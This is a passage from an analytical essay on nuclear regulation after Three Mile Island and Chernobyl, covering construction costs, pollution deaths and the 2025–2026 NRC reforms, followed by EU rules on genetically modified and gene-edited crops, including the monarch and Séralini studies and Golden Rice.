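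The roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from natural sources. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was less than 100 millirem. Radiation experts usually assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with about one fatal cancer for every 2,000 rem spread over a population. Two million people at 1 millirem each receive 2,000 rem in total, so the expected toll is about one death, in a population where some 400,000 people would die of cancer anyway. No health study could detect one extra death, and the assumption is extrapolated from much higher doses. The main harm to health seems to have been severe but short-lived mental distress among nearby residents.

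*The China Syndrome* opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident. In this thriller, a television reporter witnesses a near-meltdown at a Californian plant, and one character warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. In polls by CBS News and the *New York Times*, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in July 1977 to 46% in April 1979. These polls cannot separate the film's effect from the accident's because the two came so close together.

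During the crisis, the newsreader Walter Cronkite told viewers that the horror "could get much worse" (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024, *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*). President Carter, who had worked on naval reactors, visited the plant four days after the accident began. By one anecdotal account, he told his staff that the accident was minor but did not say so publicly because he feared the anti-nuclear wing of his party.

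The alarm also had some basis. A 1975 government study had put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and American power reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years by 1979. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown by then would have been about 2.5%. Although the accident hurt almost nobody, it had what Slovic calls signal value, because it gave good reason to suspect that the estimate was too low.

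The NRC responded with stricter requirements for fire protection, backup water supplies, relief valves and the systems that seal off the containment building (the airtight shell around the reactor). It changed operator training, control rooms and emergency drills, and stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

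### Why changing the rules during construction is expensive

A safety rule costs much less to meet if a company knows about it before construction starts. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), from the Washington think tank IFP, gives the example of a pipe that must pass through a beam. An engineer who knows this in advance can easily design the beam to fit. If the beam is already in place, workers may have to cut and reinforce a hole, or engineers may have to redesign the piping if the beam can't take one. That can disrupt other work on a site that may employ 5,000 people.

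The energy analyst Charles Komanoff, cited by IFP, described reactors of the 1970s as built in an "environment of constant change". Nobody could say in advance what a plant would include, so companies had to agree to cover whatever the work cost, which gave contractors little reason to economise. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, even a small change to stop two parts from colliding needed a report, an engineer's evaluation, a new drawing and an approval. There were thousands of such changes, and each took days or weeks, so the crew had to move to another job and come back later.

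A 1980 study of workers at nuclear sites found that they lost 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordinating with other crews, and nearly 6 to redoing work. Either rule changes or bad management can cause all three kinds of delay.

Delay also adds interest. Suppose a company spends evenly while building a plant and pays 7% annual interest on the money until the plant opens. Interest then adds about 23% to the cost if construction takes six years, and 54% if it takes twelve.

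IFP cites an estimate that the safety changes after Three Mile Island added 10% to the labour cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of its materials. Costs rose much more at plants already under construction. If the estimate is right, much of the increase came from changing the rules during construction, and the NRC could have achieved most of the same safety improvements for far less money by applying the rules only to new designs. But it would then have let companies finish dozens of reactors with weaknesses it knew about.

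### Did the accident cause the rise in costs?

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tried to answer this in 2016 with the construction costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. They used overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Their summary, the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, reports that costs and building times "explode" for American reactors under construction at the time of the accident. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the policy researcher Roger Pielke cites their finding that the median cost of the reactors in this group that were completed was 2.8 times that of earlier plants.

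Pielke attributes the increase to physical rework rather than financing. Overnight costs exclude interest, so interest cannot explain the increase, but the figures don't show whether it came from rework, extra equipment, higher wages or poor management.

The two groups of reactors also started at different times, and costs were already rising steeply. According to a 2022 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 48 of the reactors started between 1967 and 1978 were finished before the accident, and costs within this group rose by 190%. If costs had kept rising by 15% for each year that construction started later, a reactor started four years after another would have cost 1.75 times as much even without the accident. The accident would then have to explain a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.8.

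*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) divides the cost of one standard Westinghouse reactor type into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987, when the reactor design was the same. Indirect costs, which support the construction work and include engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. The rest came from the materials, equipment and labour that go directly into the plant.

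This fits the account of constant redesign, since redesign needs engineers and supervisors more than steel. The government database behind the figures lists several causes: new safety rules, companies' reactions to them, rework, inflexible quality checks, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. It gives no breakdown of how much each contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also measured how much steel and concrete workers installed per hour. Productivity by this measure fell by about 14% across American construction over the period they studied. At nuclear sites it fell five to six times as fast, with a "precipitous drop" between 1979 and 1980. The timing is the study's best evidence that the accident itself raised costs, because a gradual trend would not produce a sudden fall in that year.

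To separate safety from other causes, they modelled the containment building in detail. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of that increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work on site, and the rest to design changes, declining worker performance and other factors. IFP says regulation caused at least 30% of the increase in nuclear plant costs between 1976 and 1988, but the 30% applies only to the containment building, whose direct costs were 3–4% of the cost of a plant. About 80% of the building's cost increase came after 1987, so the figure is weak evidence about the years around the accident. The share due to safety rules could also be more than 30%, because some of the design changes were partly for safety.

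Regulation had been growing for years before the Three Mile Island accident. IFP quotes Komanoff's count of government guides to acceptable reactor design and construction, which rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. An industry group estimated that changes during the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity and tripled the engineering. Some of these changes followed events that few people now remember. In 1971, a court ordered fuller environmental reviews, which, according to Pielke, stopped all reactor licensing for 18 months. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned the cables of several backup safety systems that were supposed to be independent of one another, and the NRC wrote new fire rules. This history makes it more plausible that regulation raised costs, but it weakens the case that one famous accident was responsible.

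In *Three Mile Island*, Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident, when the industry already faced serious economic problems. Poberejsky and Gex reply that even more cancellations came between 1979 and 1984. They count 32 reactors that companies abandoned during construction from 1980 to 1984, compared with only three before the accident.

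Both counts can be right. Before 1979, companies mostly cancelled reactors they had not begun to build, as one would expect when electricity demand grows more slowly than forecast. After 1979, they also cancelled reactors on which they had already spent a great deal. The accident probably contributed to this, but so did the slow growth in demand, and one cannot tell from the number of cancellations alone how much each mattered.

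Lovering and colleagues found that costs rose less in other countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea, which suggests that something in the United States pushed costs up further. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that costs rose almost everywhere from the 1970s onwards, and that the Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also think that leaving out interest hides much of the problem. They "fully agree" that the Three Mile Island accident raised costs, through both stricter requirements and longer construction, but think people give it too much of the blame.

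Political opposition may also have raised costs, independently of the accident. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. This is only a correlation, but a general rise in construction costs would not easily explain it.

The evidence best supports a limited version of the critics' claim. The accident made reactors already under construction much more expensive, but it did so by speeding up a rise in costs that had begun about a decade earlier. The effect also varied between reactors, and managers who planned well could evidently cope with the new rules. The Breakthrough Institute points out that the St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, also under construction in 1979, took only six years to build and cost a fairly competitive $3,100 per kilowatt, while the most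 expensive plants cost nearly $11,000.

### What the rules bought

The NRC says that the changes "significantly enhanced" safety, but it is judging its own work. The accident record gives some independent support. American power reactors had one meltdown in their first 500 or so reactor-years and have had none in roughly 4,500 since. But even if the risk had never changed, a single meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years would have had a 10% chance of falling in the first 500, so the record suggests an improvement but doesn't prove one.

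There is better evidence that the plants became more reliable. Poberejsky and Gex report that American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum possible output until 1985, and 90% by 2000. In a fleet of about 100 reactors, that increase adds as much electricity as 33 new reactors running at 90%, which is about the number that companies abandoned during construction in the early 1980s.

Safety rules and better training may have contributed to this, since a plant that breaks down less often is usually safer and more productive. But companies also gained experience, and some of the later improvement followed the deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s. Research cited in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that deregulation made reactors more efficient with no detectable loss of safety.

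Part of the improvement may be due to self-regulation. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was at low power and survived, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. INPO's job included spreading such lessons. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO worked because executives realised that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Pielke notes that under American law, the owners of every other reactor may have to pay up to $158 million per reactor towards the damages after a major accident.

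But Rees thought that INPO's influence depended partly on the possibility that the NRC would step in. INPO's inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result, until the NRC shut it down in 1987 after finding that operators had been asleep on duty. The case therefore supports combining industry oversight with government regulation more than replacing regulators with an industry body.

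Whether the rules were worth their cost depends mostly on how likely a disaster was without them. Suppose they add $1 billion to the cost of a reactor that runs for 40 years, and that a disaster costs $68 billion, the figure Makarin and colleagues report for the emergency response and clean-up at Chernobyl. Ignoring deaths and interest, the rules pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of such a disaster by at least 1 in 2,720. If the yearly chance without the rules was only 1 in 20,000, even eliminating it would not be worth the money. If it was 1 in 500, the rules would pay for themselves by reducing it by less than a fifth.

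One meltdown in 500 reactor-years makes the higher figure conceivable for meltdowns, but the containment held at Three Mile Island, so that meltdown was not a disaster on this scale. The Cato Institute reaches a similarly uncertain conclusion. More expensive reactors have been safer by some measures, but nobody knows whether the extra safety was worth the price.

Strict rules for new reactors can also raise the risk of accidents by keeping older reactors in use. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl, democracies came to rely on reactors that were, on average, nearly four years older than those in other countries. Older reactors and older designs have more accidents, so a country that stops building reactors may keep running the plants it has most reason to replace.

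### The harm from reactors that nobody built

Electricity from coal and gas kills people mainly through air pollution. Our World in Data estimates deaths per terawatt-hour from both accidents and pollution. Its figures can be used to calculate roughly how many more people die when coal or gas plants generate the electricity that an unbuilt reactor would have supplied. A large, one-gigawatt reactor running at 90% of capacity produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year.

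| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths per year for one reactor's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 24.6 | 194 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it uses a low death toll for Chernobyl. If the accident eventually kills 60,000 people, which is near the top of mainstream estimates, the nuclear rate would rise to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, because the world's reactors have produced around 100,000 terawatt-hours. That is still about a fortieth of the rate for coal and less than a quarter of the rate for gas. The coal figure is also uncertain because it comes from a 2007 study of European plants. A modern plant with good filters kills fewer people, and an unfiltered one in a crowded region kills more.

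At these rates, replacing all 32 reactors that companies abandoned between 1980 and 1984 would cause about 6,200 deaths a year if coal were used, or about 700 if gas were used. The accident caused only some of the cancellations, and some of the plants would have had too few customers anyway, so the deaths attributable to it must be fewer. But even a few hundred deaths a year is far more than the single death expected from the accident's radiation.

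Poberejsky and Gex estimate a much larger toll of 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020, or about 56,000 a year. In their scenario without the accident, the United States would have had 200 more reactors, with each reactor about three times as powerful, and nuclear power would have supplied about 94% of the country's electricity. They infer the extra power from a link between patents and reactor size. Costs were already rising so fast that one accident is very unlikely to account for the difference between that grid and the present one, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

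Actual reactor closures provide firmer evidence than reactors that might have been built. Germany shut about half of its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Makarin and colleagues cite a study which found that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power, and that the extra air pollution and other effects cost the country between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

These deaths are much less salient than a meltdown. Nobody can identify who died because a company cancelled a reactor in 1982, and doctors do not record coal as a cause of death. A regulator whose only job is reactor safety also has little reason to count these deaths. Cato puts the damage from coal's ordinary air pollution at up to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $470 million a year for the output of one reactor. A rule that prevents a company from replacing a coal plant with a reactor can therefore do a lot of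 harm that the nuclear regulator never counts.

### The estimate of 318 million life years

The largest estimate of this kind concerns Chernobyl, the 1986 explosion in Soviet Ukraine that spread radioactive material across Europe. In a preliminary draft, Makarin and colleagues estimate that the resulting slowdown in reactor construction has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide.

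They start from the number of operating reactors in 34 countries. After 1986, the average country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year than before. Over 34 countries and 38 years, that adds up to 389 missing reactors, more than the 363 that existed in 1985. They then use satellite images to measure particle pollution around new plants, and find that it fell by more than 15% over the nearest city once a plant opened. Using standard estimates of how pollution shortens lives, they calculate that each plant saves 816,058 years of life. Multiplying that by 389 gives roughly 318 million years of life.

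The calculation assumes that countries would have kept adding reactors at the earlier pace for nearly four decades. In the United States, this would have meant 173 reactors on top of the 90 operating in 1985, although American companies had been cancelling projects for years because of cost and weak demand. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) likewise treats the accident as one of several reasons for the industry's decline.

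The timing also gives reason to doubt that Chernobyl caused the slowdown. Growth fell immediately after the accident, but a large reactor takes many years to plan and build. Except where governments closed plants or left them unfinished, the shortage of new reactors in the late 1980s must have resulted from decisions made before Chernobyl. Some of those decisions may have followed Three Mile Island, but others came before it.

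Another problem with the multiplication is that it combines a count of 389 missing reactors with a pollution estimate that compares the air before and after the opening of a whole plant, which often has two or more reactors. The calculation also attributes as many lost years of life to a reactor missing since 2020 as to one missing since 1990.

The death rates in the table can be used to check the published figure. If the shortfall of 389 reactors had grown at a steady pace, each reactor would have been missing for 19 years on average. If coal had replaced them all, and each death from pollution shortened a life by 10 years, the total would be 1.4 million deaths and about 14 million years of life lost. That is less than a twentieth of the published figure. Coal plants in crowded Asian cities may be several times as deadly as the European plants behind the table, but this is unlikely to explain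 the whole difference. Makarin and colleagues warn that their number "should not be interpreted literally", and they do not estimate how many accidents the missing reactors might have had.

Their evidence on lobbying does not depend on this calculation. They suspected that fossil fuel interests had used Chernobyl against a competitor, so they compared how the same members of the US Congress voted before and after the accident. Before it, donations from fossil fuel companies were not associated with fewer pro-nuclear votes. Afterwards they were, mainly in close votes. Fossil fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40% relative to other companies' donations in the 1986 election cycle, although this estimate is imprecise.

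Newspapers that had relied more on fossil fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it, even though fossil fuel companies did not buy more advertisements. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often than other members. The sponsored members did not speak more about health or clean water, so general concern for public safety is unlikely to explain the change.

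The number of reactors the lobbying prevented can't be determined from these results, and politicians who received more money may have differed in other ways. But the British evidence especially is hard to explain unless coal interests saw an opportunity. Kuran and Sunstein count companies among those who deliberately spread alarm, and the coal interests spreading it here had a commercial reason to make the dangers of nuclear power more salient than those of coal, which killed far more people.

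### Loosening the rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing, with an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. By late 2026 the NRC had finished some of this work and proposed much more.

In July the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. The industry journalist Sonal Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, suggested it might be the most consequential in a generation. In September the agency proposed a broader revision, which, according to Newsroom America, would remove outdated requirements and give existing plants and new applicants more flexibility.

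The NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order on 22 October, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The rule lets companies support their applications with test data from demonstration reactors built by the Departments of Energy and War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements and identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own. Eight days later, the NRC finished a rule on hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. Newsroom America reports that this rule is meant to settle most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months.

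In November the NRC announced a narrower role for its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts. The committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other questions that matter for safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Its chairman supported the change.

The history of costs supports some of these reforms more than others. The best-documented cost increases came from changes during construction, and the order directs the NRC to set clearer limits on them. However, Pielke notes that Congress has not put those limits into law, so a later administration could remove them. A company that plans to spend a decade building a reactor may not be very reassured by limits that could be gone before it finishes.

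The case for faster reviews before construction is weaker. Pielke calculates that each extra year of review adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project, at 7% interest. This estimate is too high, because a company that has not started building has not yet borrowed most of the $10 billion. Review before construction is also the cheapest time to find a design mistake. If shorter reviews lead engineers to discover more problems after the concrete is in place, the reforms could bring back the kind of rework that made reactors so expensive in the 1980s.

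Other critics fear that the government is now making the opposite mistake. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the order would weaken the NRC's independence and endanger the public. These worries grew when President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the agency's commissioners, a few weeks after signing the order. Before 1979, too, years without serious harm to the public had encouraged companies and regulators to believe reactors were already safe enough.

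If the critics are right, it may take a long time to find out. Suppose looser rules raised each reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000. With about 95 American reactors, the chance of going ten years without a meltdown would fall only from 95% to 83%. The NRC would probably have to detect the higher risk from smaller failures, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

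## Genetically modified crops: rules triggered by the method instead of the hazard

Europe adopted its strict rules on genetically modified (GM) crops after a scandal about beef, without any prior accident involving a GM crop. Whether the rules apply to a plant depends mainly on how its breeders made it. Critics say the rules burden harmless plants and miss some risky ones. Defenders reply that in the 1990s nobody knew enough to tell which plants were risky.

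### One trait under two kinds of rule

A GM crop is a plant whose DNA people have altered in a way that mating or natural recombination would not. Most GM crops on the market are transgenic, meaning they carry a gene from a species that cannot breed with the crop. Nearly all of them tolerate a weedkiller, make their own insecticide, or both. Those that make insecticide are called Bt crops, after *Bacillus thuringiensis*, the soil bacterium that supplied the gene.

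Plant breeders also alter DNA in ways that few people think of as genetic modification. Since the middle of the 20th century, they have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals that cause random mutations and kept the few plants that turned out useful. This method has produced more than 3,000 varieties, including red grapefruit and a barley used for whisky.

Gene editing, mostly done with a tool called CRISPR, changes DNA at a chosen place. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) states that about 92% of reported crop edits disable a gene through a small change. Standard laboratory tests usually can't distinguish such a change from a natural mutation.

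A method-based rule applies to a plant because of the technique that produced it, while a trait-based rule applies because of what the plant does, such as surviving a weedkiller. Several techniques can produce that kind of trait. Imidazolinones are weedkillers that block an enzyme plants need to grow, and a tiny change in the gene for that enzyme makes a plant tolerant. Breeders have produced this change in oilseed rape with mutagenic chemicals, and gene editing could produce the same change. A company could also make the plant tolerant of a different weedkiller, glyphosate, by inserting a bacterial gene.

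| How breeders obtain the tolerance | EU rules now | EU rules from July 2028 | Canada, if the trait is new to the crop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical mutation | No GM approval needed | No GM approval needed | Safety review |
| Gene editing | Full GM approval | GM approval, somewhat adapted | Safety review |
| Inserted bacterial gene | Full GM approval | Full GM approval | Safety review |

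Canadian regulators reviewed an imidazolinone-tolerant oilseed rape in 1995 even though its breeders had used only chemical mutation. In the EU, farmers can grow plants bred this way without GM approval. American rules don't fully match either approach, because for decades the Department of Agriculture's review depended largely on whether developers had used DNA from a plant pest.

EU law exempts the older methods because people have used them for a long time without evident harm. That is a sensible reason to worry less about them, but the record covers only crops that breeders have already made, so it gives little assurance about a new trait. In a 2004 report, the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, judged that mutation by radiation or chemicals was the most likely of the common breeding methods to cause unintended genetic changes.

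### From mad cow disease to a halt on approvals

In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what genetic modification was, and Europe had almost no rules on it until 1990. Opinion turned quickly against GM crops a few years later. *Go Mobilize*, a history of the European protests written to draw lessons for AI campaigners, links the change to events in 1996 and 1997, when the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef, the first GM crops arrived, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

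Neither the beef scandal nor the sheep was evidence about GM maize. But the scandal was fair evidence about regulators. British ministers had spent years assuring people that beef was safe, so consumers had a reason to discount the next official assurance about food. Sentience Institute, a research group that has studied the spread of GM food, also finds that safety incidents can turn opinion against an unrelated technology.

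Newspapers wrote more about GM crops in these years and took a more hostile tone. *Go Mobilize* gives the tone more weight than the amount of coverage. This looks partly like an availability cascade, though many people may have seen no reason to accept even a small risk for food that was no better and barely cheaper. The protests were small. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied the offices of the seed company Monsanto, and others took off their clothes at a World Food Summit.

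In 1997, several governments banned GM crops that the EU had already approved. By the spring of 1999, campaigners had persuaded all the major supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products. That June, five governments announced that they would block new approvals, which had in practice stopped the year before. The European Commission gave the next approval in May 2004, allowing one kind of Bt maize to be eaten but not planted, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

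During the halt, the EU tightened its law. Directive 2001/18/EC requires an environmental risk assessment before each GM organism is released and monitoring by the company afterwards, and it limits each approval to ten years. Two regulations in 2003 added safety assessment, labelling and tracing for GM food. Regnault-Roger and colleagues, who favour reform, say the required studies often bring the cost of developing a crop to tens of millions of euros, which only large multinational companies can afford.

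The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on procedural grounds, though the United States also wanted to sell more of its crops (Kenneally, 2026). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether Europe could require prior approval, so the strict rules stayed in place.

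GM crops are still rare on European farms. The New Atlantis' *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods* puts the American area under GM crops at almost 600 times the European area, which is mostly maize in Spain. European livestock nevertheless eat large amounts of imported GM soya. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, from ITIF, a think tank that favours innovation, attributes the general collapse of agricultural biotechnology in Europe to burdensome regulation. The rules must have contributed, since field trials became very hard to arrange. But supermarkets had given up GM ingredients two years before the 2001 directive, so even a company that won approval quickly would have had trouble finding a buyer.

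### The 2018 ruling and the law of 2026

The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne went to court over herbicide-tolerant rape varieties that were exempt from the EU's GM rules because breeders had produced them by mutation. The union objected largely to the trait, but the EU's Court of Justice based its July 2018 ruling on the breeding method. It held that only mutation techniques with a long safety record were exempt, and that plants made with techniques developed mostly since 2001 fell under the GM rules. A breeder therefore needed GM approval to make a single known change with CRISPR, but not to produce thousands of random mutations with chemicals.

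Three years later, the European Commission concluded that the old law was unfit for many gene-edited plants. Inspectors also had trouble applying it, because no laboratory can prove how a breeder obtained a DNA sequence that could also have arisen naturally.

The EU adopted the replacement, Regulation 2026/1388, on 17 June 2026. It has been in force since 16 July, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028, and that gene-edited plants remain subject to the existing GM rules until then. A few provisions already apply, including one setting up a group of experts on patents, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British agriculture ministry. The Commission still has to write the detailed rules for verifying a plant's category, and it collected evidence for them in September.

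The law creates two categories. Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen naturally or from conventional breeding, judged by the size and number of the changes to their DNA. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, most GM rules no longer apply to it. Category 2 covers the other gene-edited plants, which still need approval and labels. The law does not cover transgenic plants, which remain under the old rules. England has a similar system for what it calls precision-bred plants.

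EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes this as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made. That is only partly right, because someone who produces a plant by radiation never has to show that it meets the limits for category 1. The limits are also only a rough guide to hazard, since changing one letter of DNA can make a plant immune to a weedkiller, while a dozen other changes may do nothing.

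The law does regulate partly by trait, since gene-edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. The preamble of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) explains that careless use of tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and more spraying "regardless of the breeding technique". By that reasoning, the restriction should also cover tolerant plants produced by chemical mutation, but it doesn't. The separate laws on weedkillers don't justify this difference, because they apply equally to gene-edited crops.

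Opponents think the law goes too far in the other direction. In the Council of the EU (2026), where national ministers meet, six countries voted against it and three abstained. Slovakia's agriculture ministry argued that category 1 violates the precautionary principle in the EU treaties, the news agency TASR reported. In September Slovakia sued to overturn the law, and a group led by the German organic seed breeder Dottenfelder Bio-Saat brought a second case, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* on the campaign website GMWatch. Neither lawsuit automatically suspends the law.

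SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports Slovakia, objects most to the loss of labels. Under the new law, food made from category 1 plants needs no GM label. However, seed bags must identify the plants, and a public database must list them (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Organic farmers may not use plants from either category. Countries can still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants. In February, the EU's highest court upheld Italy's ban on one type of maize, an older GM crop (Court of Justice of the EU, *Member States may under certain conditions prohibit the cultivation of GMOs*, 2026).

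### The butterfly and the rats

Two animal studies gave the public its most memorable images of harm from GM crops. In the first, published in *Nature* in May 1999, the entomologist John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize and fed them to monarch caterpillars. After four days, 44% of these caterpillars had died, while all those fed leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen survived. Within days, the European Commission suspended its work on approving another Bt maize.

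The experiment established a hazard, but it could not establish the risk because Losey and colleagues had not measured how much pollen was on the leaves or how much caterpillars encounter in a field. In 2001 several teams published those measurements in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Pollen from the most widely grown types of Bt maize had no detectable short-term effect at the densities found in fields. One type was much more toxic, but farmers grew little of it and it soon left the market. A 2004 study that exposed caterpillars for longer found that about 24% fewer reached adulthood. Because few monarchs encounter that much pollen, this amounted to 0.6% extra mortality across the population.

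GM crops may have harmed monarchs more through weedkiller than through poisonous pollen. Monarch caterpillars eat only milkweed, which used to grow among the maize and soya of the American Midwest. Farmers who planted glyphosate-tolerant crops could spray their whole field and kill the milkweed. The ecologists John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that milkweed in the region declined by 58% between 1999 and 2010, and that the number of monarchs produced there fell by 81%. A 2019 study of museum specimens disputed the connection, finding that both milkweed and monarchs had been declining since about 1950. If Pleasants and Oberhauser are even partly right, poisonous pollen was a memorable but unrepresentative hazard. The larger hazard came from weedkiller tolerance, and a tolerant crop made by chemical mutation could have caused the same harm.

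The second study has held up much worse. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues published a two-year study of 200 rats. Some ate a glyphosate-tolerant maize called NK603, some drank water containing the weedkiller Roundup, and some had both. The paper reported more tumours and earlier deaths among these rats than in the control group, and included photographs of rats with enormous tumours. Journalists who wanted an early copy had to promise not to show it to other scientists. One French magazine put "Yes, GMOs are poisons!" on its cover.

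The breed of rat used often develops tumours in old age whatever it eats, and each group had only ten animals of each sex. If every rat had a 50% chance of a tumour on any diet, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of nine treated groups of ten would have eight or more rats with tumours. The European Food Safety Authority judged the design inadequate to support the conclusions. The journal retracted the paper in 2013 because the results were inconclusive, but said it had found no sign of fraud. Another journal republished the paper in 2014.

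The EU then funded a more rigorous test. Researchers fed NK603 to rats of a less tumour-prone breed for two years, with 50 of each sex in each group, and reported in 2019 that it had not harmed them. By then the original study had influenced policy. Kenya banned imports of GM food weeks after the study appeared and kept the ban until a severe drought in 2022.

### Safety and yields

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies report, reviewed about 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Western Europe, where they had eaten much less. It found no difference in cancer, obesity, kidney disease or allergies that could be attributed to GM food. Such a comparison would detect a large effect but easily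 miss a small one. The report recommended that regulators decide which plants to test based on the novelty and potential hazard of their traits, not the breeding method.

*Regulating Genetic Engineering*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that more than 300 researchers signed a statement calling the scientific consensus on GM crop safety "an artificial construct". They are right that "GM crops are safe" is too broad, because a new trait could be dangerous. But the signatures are not evidence of harm, and in three decades of consumption nobody has confirmed an illness caused by an approved GM food.

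The evidence on yields is more mixed. In a 2014 analysis of 147 studies, the agricultural economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that, on average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, reduced pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. Yields rose by about 25% for insect-resistant crops and 9% for weedkiller-tolerant ones, and the gains were larger in poor countries. Critics replied that the first farmers to adopt new seed tend to be better farmers, and that companies often put GM traits into their best varieties.

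Later research has addressed some of these problems. A 2018 analysis of maize by Elisa Pellegrino and colleagues compared GM plants with nearly identical plants that lacked the added gene, and still found yield gains of 6% to 25%. Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender (2023) compared national yields before and after GM seed became available. They estimated that without GM crops the world would have needed 3.4% more cropland to match its 2019 output, and that national bans had limited the gain from GM crops to a third of its potential.

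The National Academies, by contrast, found little evidence that GM traits had made American yields grow faster. The two findings are compatible. American farmers already controlled most pests with sprays, so a plant that made its own insecticide helped them more by saving money than by preventing crop losses. Indian cotton farmers with few good sprays had much more to gain. European farmers have therefore probably lost less per hectare from Europe's refusal of GM crops than farmers in Africa and Asia have lost from similar policies.

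### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Golden Rice is the best-known example of a benefit that strict rules may have prevented. Scientists added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds an estimated 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and about half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They treated approval as a decision that a government can postpone but not easily reverse, and calculated that postponement made sense only if officials valued the dangers at $199 million a year or more. They took that figure as a measure of the political power of the rice's opponents.

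The calculation assumes that the rice was available from about 2000. The rice developed by then contained very little beta-carotene, and a version with about 20 times as much appeared only in 2005. Breeders still had to transfer the trait into varieties farmers wanted, and one promising line turned out to have a damaged growth gene and poor yields. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these failures, not activists, had delayed the rice. If no usable variety could have existed before 2010, most of the estimated 1.4 million years disappears.

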